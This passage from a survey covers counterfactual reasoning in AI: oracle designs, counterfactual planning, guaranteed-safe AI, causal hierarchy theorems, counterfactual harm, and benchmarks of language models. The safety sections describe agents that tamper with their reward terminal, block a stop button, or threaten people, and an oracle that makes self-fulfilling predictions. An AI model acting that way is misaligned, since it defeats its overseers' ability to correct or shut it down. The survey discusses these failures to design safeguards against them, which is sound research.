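Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to reward the oracle only for answers that nobody sees. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. In all other cases the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. If F is the quantity to predict and o the answer, the reward is

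R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 otherwise, and S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. The best answer is therefore the value to expect if nobody reads it.

This design also uses a conditional probability, but it avoids the problem of the coin and the arm because the answer is hidden at random. Supposing that the answer is hidden therefore gives no information about anything else. The answer is also sometimes actually hidden, so the oracle can learn from real cases.

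Armstrong and O'Rourke trained an oracle, a small neural network, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 when the oracle predicted 6. The error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for predictions that people read. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on the predictions people read could have predicted 10.5, which would have come true because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

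Avoiding self-fulfilling predictions thus makes the oracle somewhat less accurate. Its predictions suit a warning, which should describe what happens if nobody acts on it, but they are less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen after publication. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still lists predictions that change their own outcomes among the fundamental problems with oracles.

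The design also depends on what people do when the oracle's answer is hidden. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first will predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. And the oracle can predict whether a medical treatment works only if people test the treatment when its answer is hidden.

### Planning in an altered world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) makes the false premise an explicit part of the design. The agent learns a model of the real world, and the designer specifies an altered copy called the planning world. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one. In the planning world for a stop button, pressing the button does not stop the agent, so the agent has no direct reason to protect itself from the button.

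Such an agent can plan with the false premise without believing it. The planning world differs from the real one but is consistent, so it doesn't lead to absurd conclusions like those in the five-and-ten problem. The designer draws the model as a diagram of causes and effects and decides what to hold fixed by deleting or redirecting arrows.

Holtman describes an agent whose owners can correct its reward function through a terminal. Its current function gives one point per paperclip. The agent can make 10 paperclips, or it can use the terminal to install a function that gives an astronomically large reward. An agent that plans with an accurate model takes over the terminal. Holtman's agent plans with an altered model in which the current reward function also scores all future steps, so it gains nothing by tampering and makes paperclips. This agent behaves exactly like one Holtman built earlier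 with indifference methods, but the diagram makes it easier to see why.

Redirecting an arrow removes only the incentives that pass through it. The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal but may still dismantle the terminal for scrap metal. Because it models people realistically, it may also predict that threatening them into producing paperclips would work better if it first blocked their access to the stop button. Holtman lists several such failures, argues that no design can remove all of them, and recommends several independent safeguards. The problem of sub-agents that ignore the button remained unsolved here too.

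Holtman also describes an oracle that plans as if its screen stayed blank. Nobody has to hide real answers, but the system then never observes people looking at a blank screen and must extrapolate from other cases.

### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring a proof, or at least a firm bound on the probability of harm, before an AI's output takes effect. A world model predicts what would happen after a given output, a safety specification defines which results are acceptable, and a verifier checks the output against both. If the system works, the harmful events it reasons about never happen, because it blocks the outputs that would cause them.

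The world model determines what stays fixed when the verifier checks an output. Engineers can write one by hand for an aircraft controller. For systems that deal with economies or ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues expect machine learning will have to produce it, preferably in a form that experts can audit. AI systems have become much better at formal proof since 2024, so the verifier is now less of an obstacle than the world model.

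The definition requires the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. This is the completeness assumption behind Reiter's axioms on a much larger scale. The natural objection is the qualification problem, as with the missing firing pin. As a real example, Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

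Their main protection is to overestimate what might happen. A model can allow for every way a person might respond, and the verifier must show that the output is safe for each one. This answers part of the objection. If the goal is to keep Fred alive, a model in which any gun might fire doesn't need to include firing pins. But if the model allows too much, no output passes verification. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online reply by a co-author of the proposal, a reader asked how anyone could produce such an overestimate for human psychology. People can react to a message in so many ways that a model which includes them all may rule out every message.

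Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that the guarantee can account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, this bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The calculation is sound, but somebody still has to justify ε, and it is hard to estimate the chance that the model omits something nobody has noticed.

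Second, they argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because a plan needs only one route that works, and the agent can correct it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every relevant side effect in advance.

Their third reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over testing alone because outsiders can examine and dispute explicit assumptions, but it doesn't help with conditions nobody thought of.

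For those conditions, monitoring during use is more promising. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching for signs that the model is wrong and handing control to a backup system. As with the inaction baselines, stopping may be dangerous, so a self-driving car would need a backup that can bring it to a safe state. Monitoring allows the conclusion "safe" to be revised, as default reasoning was meant to do, but a monitor can react only to errors that show up before the damage occurs.

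Since then, the dispute has largely been about how much such proofs can guarantee about the physical world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that proofs based on models of physical systems can give strong guarantees. One response is that engineers should design systems whose safety can be verified instead of trying to verify existing ones. In 2026 the University of York made a related point about autonomous machines, that a better world model is only part of a safety case, which also needs evidence about its assumptions and the limits within which it holds. The proposal is most convincing where designers control those limits. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens.

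## Theorems on what an agent can learn about counterfactuals

In the work described so far, people supplied the selection criterion, whether as an ordering of models, a list of causes, a baseline or a causal graph. An agent with enough experience might learn it instead. Together, several theorems published since 2020 suggest that an agent can learn a great deal from experience about what its actions will do, but usually cannot learn what would have happened in a particular case if it had acted differently.

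### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels:

- **Association:** what does seeing one thing tell us about another? For example, what does a symptom indicate about a disease? In symbols, P(y | x).
- **Intervention:** what will happen if we do something? Will my headache go away if I take an aspirin? In symbols, P(y | do(x)).
- **Counterfactual:** what would have happened if we had acted differently, given what did happen? Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? In symbols, P(yₓ | x′, y′), where x′ and y′ are the actual facts and yₓ is the result if X had been x.

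*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the levels with an invented drug that helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom are resistant.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How many patients survive among those who took the drug, and among those who didn't? | 74% and 32% |
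| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone took it, and if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual | Of those who didn't take it and died, how many would have survived with it? | 2% |

The association makes the drug look good for everyone because the doctors are good at choosing who gets it. A randomized trial would reveal the figures for the intervention, but no trial can reveal the last figure, because those patients are dead. As *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) explains, we can't re-run an experiment on people who took a drug to see how they would have done without it. Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate the 2 per cent only because they had written all the equations themselves.

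### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost every structural causal model, complete data at one level are not enough to answer every question at a higher level. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

The proof constructs a second model that matches the original at the lower level but differs from it at the higher level. A model can match all the observations but not the experiments if a single hidden cause produces every correlation and no observed variable affects any other. A model can match all the experiments but not the counterfactuals if it includes two kinds of individual who respond differently to the same intervention and swaps their responses in a small fraction of cases. The averages stay the same, so every experiment gives the same result, but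 different individuals now benefit.

Exceptions do exist. If Y always copies X, for example, experiments settle every counterfactual about them.

### Two coins

A small variation on one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples shows how much two models can differ. Let X = 1 mean that a patient takes a drug and Y = 1 that the patient survives. Let U be an unmeasured fact about the patient, such as whether they carry a certain gene. X and U are independent fair coin flips. In model A, Y equals U. In model B, Y is 1 exactly when X and U differ.

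| Hidden fact | A, without drug | A, with drug | B, without drug | B, with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | dies | dies | dies | survives |
| U = 1 | survives | survives | survives | dies |

In model A the drug does nothing. In model B it saves half the patients and kills the other half. In both models, each of the four combinations of treatment (X) and outcome (Y) occurs a quarter of the time, and half the patients survive whether we give the drug to everyone or to nobody. We therefore can't distinguish the models by experimenting on X, however many patients we study.

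A patient who did not take the drug and died has X = 0 and Y = 0, and both models imply that U = 0. If this patient had taken the drug, they would still have died according to model A but would have survived according to model B. If a fraction q of patients follow model B and the rest follow model A, the data look the same, and the probability that the drug would have saved this patient is q. The data are therefore consistent with any value of this probability from 0 to 1.

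This is much like a theory with two extensions, with the data in place of the axioms. A cautious reasoner can predict the result of any trial but draws no conclusion about the dead patient. In the shooting story, we can find out whether guns come unloaded by opening the chamber after a wait, but here we can't make a comparable check unless somebody finds a way to measure U. Preferring as few causal links as possible would select model A, but this is a selection criterion like those in circumscription, and it gives the wrong answer if the drug works as in model B.

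Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved that it is impossible in general to find a better criterion and confirm it by experiment. They counted an assumption as verifiable if some series of tests would eventually accept it when it is true, while keeping the risk of accepting it when it is false below a fixed limit. No assumption strong enough to license arbitrary counterfactual conclusions is verifiable, even if the learner sees a result from every conceivable experiment at each step. Any experimental results that fit such an assumption have others arbitrarily close to them that violate it.

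Experiments can measure some counterfactual quantities if they use a special kind of randomization. Yang and Bareinboim study these quantities in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*. For instance, a trial could record what each doctor was about to prescribe and then assign the treatment at random. This would show how patients who were going to get the drug do without it. The trial would not distinguish model A from model B, because in both the natural choice of treatment has nothing to do with U.

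### Agents that cope with changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it makes good decisions. They measured its regret, which is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. Their theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The agent makes a decision that does not affect the rest of the environment, as when a doctor sorts patients by risk.
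- The best decision depends on how the environment works.
- The agent keeps its regret low, without retraining, after any known change from a broad class. The class includes forcing any variable to a value and choosing at random between such changes.

Under these assumptions, the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences its payoff. The model is exact when the agent has zero regret, and for small regret the model's error grows in proportion to the regret. Like the hierarchy theorem, this result holds for almost all environments.

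In the proof, we infer the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a gun is loaded after a wait and scores 1 if it is right. We want to know p, the probability that a loaded gun stays loaded.

1. We tell the agent that a random device will pick one of two procedures. With probability q, we load the gun and wait. Otherwise we load it, wait and then empty it.
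2. The gun is loaded at the end with probability q × p, so a good agent bets "loaded" when q × p is more than one half.
3. We raise q from 0 to 1 and note where the bet changes. At that point q × p = 0.5. If the bet changes at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8.
4. We repeat the procedure with the gun unloaded before the wait. If the gun is then loaded afterwards with a different probability, its state before the wait influences its state afterwards.

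An agent that does well at such bets has learned how reliably a loaded gun stays loaded, which researchers had to write into the action logics. Whether Fred will die if someone fires the gun is the same kind of question, so an agent could learn the answer from experience.

The theorem does not extend beyond that level, because Models A and B give the same payoffs for every treatment, so an agent that made perfect decisions in one would make perfect decisions in the other. The assumption about changed conditions is also very demanding. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, and point out that no agent can learn a model that its training data do not determine.

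The theorem covers only causes of the payoff, and this limit matters for side effects. If a vase doesn't affect the agent's reward, the theorem gives no reason to think that the agent knows what would break it.

### Agents that pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) varied the agent's goals instead of its environment. They assumed that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. They also assumed that the agent's policy is deterministic. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences, and its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

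The agent's choices then determine P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.8, the agent can handle 101 subgoals and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06.

This proof also uses the point where the agent switches goals. Suppose we want to know how often a robot's grip holds when it lifts a cup. We ask the robot to lift the cup 100 times and let it choose between two goals, "the grip holds at most r times" and "the grip holds more than r times", which it commits to with its first move. As we raise r, a good agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r" near the typical number of successes. If it switches at about 80, the grip holds about 80 per cent of the time.

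An agent that cares only about the immediate result needs no such model, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that one can infer nothing about the probabilities from such an agent's choices. They tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method's average error still fell as the agents managed longer goals.

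The recovered model predicts the results of actions, but it contains less causal information than the model recovered in the 2024 theorem. If a state consists of two variables, the probabilities of moving between states generally do not determine which variable influences the other at a given moment. The latches and lid of Lin's suitcase have this kind of relation. Coping with changed conditions therefore requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment.

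Later work has relaxed the assumptions of these theorems but has not extended the results to counterfactuals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the 2024 theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions in which the agent's actions do affect the environment. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes only low regret on average and allows agents that act partly at random. If the agent sees only part of the state, its memory must still distinguish histories that call for different predictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) similarly extends the 2025 result.

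Nayebi also proved that knowing exactly what each action does is generally not enough to work out what a different action would have led to on the same occasion. Working that out requires a structural causal model that specifies how chance affects the results of both actions together. The exception is again an environment without chance. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

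### Harm as a counterfactual

These limits matter for safety because a natural definition of harm is counterfactual. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define it with causal models. In the simplest case, the harm that a treatment does to a patient is

max( 0, value of the outcome without treatment − value of the outcome with treatment )

An agent that wants to avoid harm gives extra weight to the average of this quantity. Because the formula counts only losses, a benefit to one patient cannot cancel harm to another. In model A the drug harms nobody, while in model B it kills half the patients, all of whom would otherwise have lived. A cautious doctor would want to know which model is true before prescribing the drug, but no trial of the drug can settle that.

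Richens, Beard and Thompson showed that any definition of harm based only on what actually happens conflicts with basic intuitions in some cases. They also showed that standard learning algorithms, which cannot reason about counterfactuals, are bound to adopt harmful policies after some changes in conditions. They then used a model learned from randomized trials to choose drug doses. Choosing by the average effect of treatment led to needlessly harmful doses, while their method found doses that were much less harmful and just as effective. This result depends partly on the assumptions in the dose model, because trial data alone do not determine harm.

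Richens and Everitt suggested in 2024 that capable agents must have learned causal models good enough to support safety methods based on definitions like this one. Their theorem doesn't establish this for harm, because it recovers only a model of interventions. Models A and B show that two worlds can give the same results under every intervention and still differ completely in how much harm a drug does.

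Even a full causal model doesn't determine what counts as harm, because harm depends on what we compare the outcome with. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) makes this explicit by adding a default value for outcomes to the causal model. Somebody has to choose that default, as with the baseline for a side-effect penalty.

### Assumptions that narrow the answer

The hierarchy theorem allows learning about counterfactuals with the help of assumptions. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives methods for working out which causal questions can be answered from the available data, given a diagram of what influences what. Where the data don't determine a single answer, they may still narrow the range of possible answers.

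Suppose that 80 per cent of patients survive with a drug and 30 per cent without it. The drug can kill at most 20 per cent, since only 20 per cent die when they take it. If all of those patients would have lived without the drug, then 10 per cent would live either way and the drug saves the other 70 per cent. At the other extreme, it kills nobody and saves 50 per cent.

| Share of patients | Lowest | Highest | If the drug never harms anyone |
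|---|---|---|---|
| saved by the drug | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| killed by the drug | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The last column assumes monotonicity, meaning that treatment never makes anyone worse off. This assumption narrows the range to a single number and rules out model B. The assumption that Bob is never spiteful, which fixed the answer in Balke and Pearl's party example, is also a monotonicity assumption. A trial can refute monotonicity by finding a group of patients who do worse with the drug, but it cannot confirm it.

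An agent that needs to estimate harm should not assume monotonicity, because it would then conclude that there was no harm. The range is more useful, since the agent can plan for the worst case of 20 per cent. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) takes a related approach to systems that advise human experts. Such a system does harm when it leads an expert to make a wrong prediction where they would have been right alone. Under certain assumptions, designers can use data to estimate or bound the average harm and keep it below a limit they choose.

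The range narrows as the result depends less on chance. For example, if unloaded guns never kill anyone, experiments alone can establish that Fred would have lived had the gun been unloaded. The standard examples in the older literature seem to have definite answers partly because their mechanisms are reliable.

Questions about a language model's own output may be another exception. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) treats the model's choice of words as truly random, with no hidden variable determining it. Under this assumption, one can find out what the model might have written in reply to a different prompt by giving it that prompt. This works for counterfactuals about the model's text, but not about the world the text describes.

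### Decisions that need only interventions

A common reply is that agents rarely need counterfactuals. A doctor who wants as many patients as possible to survive can ignore the difference between models A and B, because treatment has the same average result in both. Richens and Everitt proved more generally that an exact causal model of interventions, with no common causes left out, is enough to find the best policy for any payoff that depends on the variables in the model. Some critics even question whether the counterfactual level is meaningful, and Bareinboim and colleagues cite A. P. Dawid as one of them.

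The reply is correct for agents that judge actions by their average results, which covers most planning. Even for these agents, counterfactuals can make learning easier. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) use a model that holds the chance events of an actual episode fixed and varies the action, so the agent can separate the effect of its action from chance. They prove conditions under which this makes learning less noisy without biasing it. When the environment was harder to predict than an action's effects, such models were easier to learn than ordinary world models and led to better policies.

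The reply fails when the objective itself refers to a counterfactual. A rule against harming anyone does this, and so does a side-effect penalty measured against what a particular person was going to do on this occasion. Designers could replace the rule against harm with one they can check in trials, such as "do not lower the chance of survival for any group of patients you can identify". The new rule would prevent many harms, but it would still permit the drug in model B, because the patients the drug kills look exactly like those it saves.

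## Tests of language models on defaults, actions and counterfactuals

A large language model learns from text instead of starting from axioms or structural equations. The most direct way to find out how it handles defaults, actions and counterfactuals is to ask it questions. Researchers have asked about Tweety and Nixon, blocks on a table, short computer programs and alternative histories.

An overall score can hide the difference between several kinds of wrong answer. Suppose a model reads the shooting story:

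- It draws an unintended conclusion if it answers that the gun came unloaded during the wait and Fred survived. This agrees with everything in the story, but nobody would accept it.
- It reverts to the actual world if the story adds that bullets heal people and it still answers that the shot kills Fred. It has dropped a premise because the premise is false in reality.
- It treats an open question as settled if the story adds that somebody may have unloaded the gun and it answers that Fred is certainly dead.

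### Defaults in ordinary language

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of default inference. The default rules were sentences like "birds fly", which people accept despite exceptions. In a typical question, the model read that adults have driving licences and that Mary doesn't have one, and had to answer yes or no to whether one can "defeasibly infer" that Mary isn't an adult.

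The main score covered the patterns experts agree on, and guessing would score 50 per cent. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 96 per cent, an early version of GPT-4 scored 93.5, and three versions of Code Llama, a model for writing programs, scored between 6 and 23. Replacing familiar words with invented ones ("zarpies live in the ocean") made little difference, so the models responded to the form of the inference and not just to facts about birds.

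One of these patterns has an anomalous extension. If we write "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" as two normal defaults, default logic gives a penguin called Tweety one extension in which it flies and one in which it doesn't. A model that answers correctly has given priority to the more specific rule, which default logic does not do by itself. The 20 patterns also include Reiter and Criscuolo's case of the student who may or may not have a job, but Kirkpatrick and Sterken left it out of the main score. They regard the inference as less secure because "students are adults" has exceptions too.

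For the Nixon diamond, the right answer is that we can't infer whether Nixon is a pacifist. The Claude models gave this answer more than 80 per cent of the time, while one version of GPT-4 Turbo did worse than chance. The paper gives conflicting results for GPT-4o.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken then told the models to reason step by step before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Among the 18 models that had scored above 75 per cent without it, accuracy fell by 11.14 percentage points on average. But while two versions of Llama 2 lost more than 40 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed, and one version of GPT-4o gained 17.

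The researchers read the incorrect answers of three models to see what had gone wrong. Some answers treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly", or required a deductive proof. Others rejected a default because the exceptions were too common, or gave good reasoning and then contradicted it in the last line. Several of these mistakes come from misreading the question, and a model that answers with a single word has less opportunity to make them. The test did not include models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, so the result may not apply to them.

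Another comparison gives more reason to doubt the high scores. From "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", we can conclude by default that Chuck is cute, but this does not follow deductively. Across the 28 models, about 80 per cent of answers were right when the question asked what follows by default, but only 25 per cent were right when it asked what follows deductively. Models that did better on the default questions tended to do worse on the deductive ones, which suggests that some of them simply tended to say yes. However, when the premises stated that Tweety doesn't fly, the models correctly declined to infer that it does in 87 per cent of their answers.

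### What an action changes and what it leaves alone

In *ActionReasoningBench*, Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024) took eight domains from a planning competition, described them in English and asked language models what was true after up to 19 actions. They worked out the correct answers with answer set programming, a non-monotonic form of logic programming in which one can write default rules directly.

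GPT-4o gave correct free-form answers to 60 per cent of the questions after one action and 57 per cent after 19. It was much better at identifying what was true of a single object than at listing the actions that were possible next. Persistence makes it easy for the action logics to handle facts that no action can change, such as whether two rooms are connected. All the models tested, however, became less accurate about these facts as the sequence of actions grew longer, while their accuracy on direct effects stayed about the same. Handa and colleagues suggest that the models overlooked the unchanging facts because no action mentioned them.

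They also added indirect effects. In the blocks world, for example, a block is clear if nothing is on top of it, and stable if it is clear and on the table. Putting a second block on a stable one makes it neither clear nor stable, though the description of the action mentions neither property. GPT-4o got no answers right when the task was to list everything that was true. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 18.4 per cent right (7 of 38).

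These scores understate how well the models handled indirect effects, because a list missing even one fact was counted as wrong. GPT-4o often did not mention the indirect effects. When asked yes/no questions about them, it was right 81 per cent of the time after one action, but 57 per cent after either 10 or 19 actions. o1-preview scored 79 per cent after 10 actions and 71 per cent after 19. There were about 20 such questions or fewer at each length. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

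Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested the philosophers' version of the frame problem, in which an agent has to judge what is relevant. Each of 13 models played a city guide and read ten facts about the city, including that mimosa was in bloom in a park, an apartment building might collapse, and trains were running late. A visitor wanted to go to the library, and then asked to continue by train to a museum. With the second request, the model was also told that the path near a café had closed. The late trains matter only for the second request.

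Oka repeated the prompt five times for each model. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 points out of 60, GPT-4o 47.0, and the small open models between 0 and 28. This is weak evidence that any of them can handle the frame problem. Fodor was concerned with searching everything one knows, which is far harder than choosing among ten listed facts. GPT-4o scored all the answers, including its own, though it did not see which model had written each one. The prompt also omits the library's location and how the streets connect, so a model can give a detailed route only by inventing one. One of the six scoring criteria was how well the answer optimized the route, so a model may even score higher by treating an open question as settled.

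### Leaving the inference to a solver

In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026), a language model translates a problem into an answer set program, with rules such as "X flies if X is a bird and we cannot derive that X is a penguin". A separate solver then computes the answer sets, which correspond to extensions in default logic. The language model either accepts the result or rewrites the program and tries again.

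One of their tests depends on the difference between having one extension and having several. For some questions, a conclusion counts only if it holds in every answer set, while for others it only has to hold in at least one. Nixon's pacifism would count only under the second standard. In another test, BoardgameQA, rules conflict but the text states which takes priority. The table gives average accuracy for five language models from 2024 and 2025.

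| Method | True in every answer set | True in at least one | Conflicts with stated priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| language model alone | 59.0% | 52.9% | 84.7% |
| with a solver for monotonic logic | 35.8% | 35.0% | 60.1% |
| with an answer set solver | 92.9% | 84.3% | 82.1% |

The first two tests require the reasoner to work out all the possible outcomes, and the answer set solver helped a great deal with them. The solver for monotonic logic scored barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. On questions about every answer set, it led to the answer "unknown" 94.5 per cent of the time, because it cannot assume that something is false when nothing implies it.

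On BoardgameQA, the answer set solver did not improve results on average. Ishay and Lee think this is because the text already gives the order of priority, which a language model can follow as a procedure. They add that the test, published in 2023, may have been in the models' training data. If their first explanation is right, language models handle conflicting defaults well when the text includes the criterion for choosing between them, and have more trouble when they must consider several outcomes at once.

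Letting the models correct their mistakes affected accuracy as much as the choice of logic did. Across all the tests, which also included planning problems and logic puzzles, the models averaged 54.6 per cent accuracy with one attempt at the program and 78.0 per cent when they could revise it. First attempts often failed simply because of a syntax error.

### Counterfactuals with something hidden

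*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) points out that many tests of counterfactuals leave out abduction, the step that infers the background conditions from what happened. If a question states every relevant fact, the model only has to change one fact and recompute, so the question is about an intervention even if it contains the words "would have".

They therefore wrote short computer programs with a hidden variable. In a simple example of the same kind, a program takes a number x, multiplies it by a hidden whole number r from 1 to 6, and returns the remainder after division by 6. With x = 2, it returned 4. What would it have returned with x = 3 and the same r?

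1. The result 4 means that r was 2 or 5, since 2 × 2 = 4, and 2 × 5 = 10 leaves a remainder of 4.
2. We change x to 3 and keep r as it was.
3. If r was 2, the program would have returned 0. If r was 5, it would have returned 3.

The right answer is "0 or 3". Vashishtha and colleagues also made a version of each such question that reveals r, which turns it into a question about an intervention. Reasoning models were almost perfect on those versions. The table shows how often the models gave the complete set of right answers when r was hidden.

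| Model | Simple branches | Longer branches | Several hidden values | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 41.7% | 4.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 54.9% | 73.0% | 41.3% | 58.5% |
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 74.4% |

The paper's figures show the reasoning models QwQ-32B and o4-mini scoring less than half on counterfactuals only for programs with several hidden values, though the paper describes the result as applying to counterfactuals in general. On longer branches, o4-mini was right nine times out of ten. Still, hiding a value made the questions harder for every model tested, even though the program and the change to x stayed the same.

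Vashishtha and colleagues found in the models' reasoning that some tried every possible value of r, and others split the problem into unnecessary cases. Trying every value works when there are only six, but it becomes slow in programs with loops. Some models assumed a value for r, such as 3, instead of inferring it, because the problem would otherwise be too complex. This treats an unknown value as known, and the assumed value may not even fit the observed result.

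They then trained small models on programs with simple branches. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on a stronger model's worked solutions raised its score on such programs from 13.9 to 59.0 per cent, but lowered its score on programs with loops from 3.3 to 2.1 per cent. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised the two scores to 67.8 and 8.1 per cent. It also improved performance on word problems with a hidden quantity, such as an unstated service fee. After this training, the remaining mistakes were often arithmetic. Models can therefore learn to infer hidden conditions, at least when they can read the equations. The limits on learning counterfactuals from data do not arise here because the programs supply the equations in full.

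### Reverting to the actual world

Counterfactuals about familiar things are difficult for a different reason, which is that the premise contradicts something the model has learned. If Paris were in Italy, for example, the Eiffel Tower would be in Italy too. To answer this way, a model has to accept the false premise and still remember that the tower is in Paris. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested models on questions that need several such steps and found that they often relied on stored knowledge alone. Simple additional training did not reliably fix this and often damaged what the models had stored.

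A model that ignored its stored knowledge would do no better, since it needs to know where the tower is. It has to give up one fact and whatever depends on it while keeping the rest, which is the problem Goodman described in his example of the match. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* also attributes the loss of accuracy mainly to the conflict between stored knowledge and the counterfactual premise.

*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) reports that special prompts and training on counterfactual examples had not fully solved the problem, particularly for multi-step deductions.

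Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, studied the conflict between current rules and familiar meanings in *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player can rewrite the rules. Walls normally block the way and lava normally kills, but a level can also have the rule that lava is safe, or that the player is the wall. Xu and colleagues took the probability that a model gave to a next move that followed from the current rules, and subtracted the probability it gave to one that fitted the usual meaning of the words. A negative number means the model favoured the familiar meaning.

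When Xu and colleagues described the rules in prose, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored −0.18, worse than the 8-billion-parameter version. When they wrote the same rules as computer code, the larger model scored +0.29. It could evidently work out the consequences of a strange rule, but the usual meanings of words like "lava" and "wall" interfered when the rule was in prose. The comparison covers only 45 scenarios and measures the model's immediate preference, though Xu and colleagues report that prompting for step-by-step reasoning did not overcome the problem either. To address it, they trained models on pairs of examples with the same map but contradictory rules, so that a model could not get both right from the map alone.

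Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found much less reversion with a different design in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of every text with invented names, dates and numbers, without changing the structure of the questions. On questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, all nine models were 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points less accurate with the invented versions. But when a model got such a question wrong, it gave the real-world answer only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of the time.

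The two sets of results are compatible. A text about an invented space programme gives a model little stored knowledge to revert to, whereas a text about safe lava still uses a word that the model associates with danger. Tighidet and colleagues also tested partly altered texts, in which familiar names appeared alongside changed facts. Accuracy fell as the share of new details rose to about half, then partly recovered as the share rose further. Conflict with stored knowledge therefore seems to make unfamiliar material harder. Making one of the models reason for longer did not close the gap in accuracy between real and invented texts.

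They also included questions that the text did not answer, where the correct response was to say so. This test gives no clear evidence that models are more likely to answer such questions when the subject is famous and they can draw on memory. The differences went in both directions, and most were too small to be statistically significant.

### Open-ended questions

Most counterfactuals that matter in history or policy have no single right answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) contains 220 of them, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. The researchers asked six models for explanations and had another model, GPT-5.4, score the answers. Half of each score depended on whether the answer explicitly supported each of its causal steps. The other half depended on a list of requirements specific to the question, including staying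 faithful to the premise and covering the main mechanisms.

The table gives each model's overall score and three of the faults that Wang and colleagues recorded. The fault percentages cover only answers that scored below 60, and one answer can have several faults.

| Model | Overall score | Drifts from the premise | Unsupported or missing causal step | Missing mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.62 | 14.5% | 49.3% | 18.8% |
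| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.11 | 30.3% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
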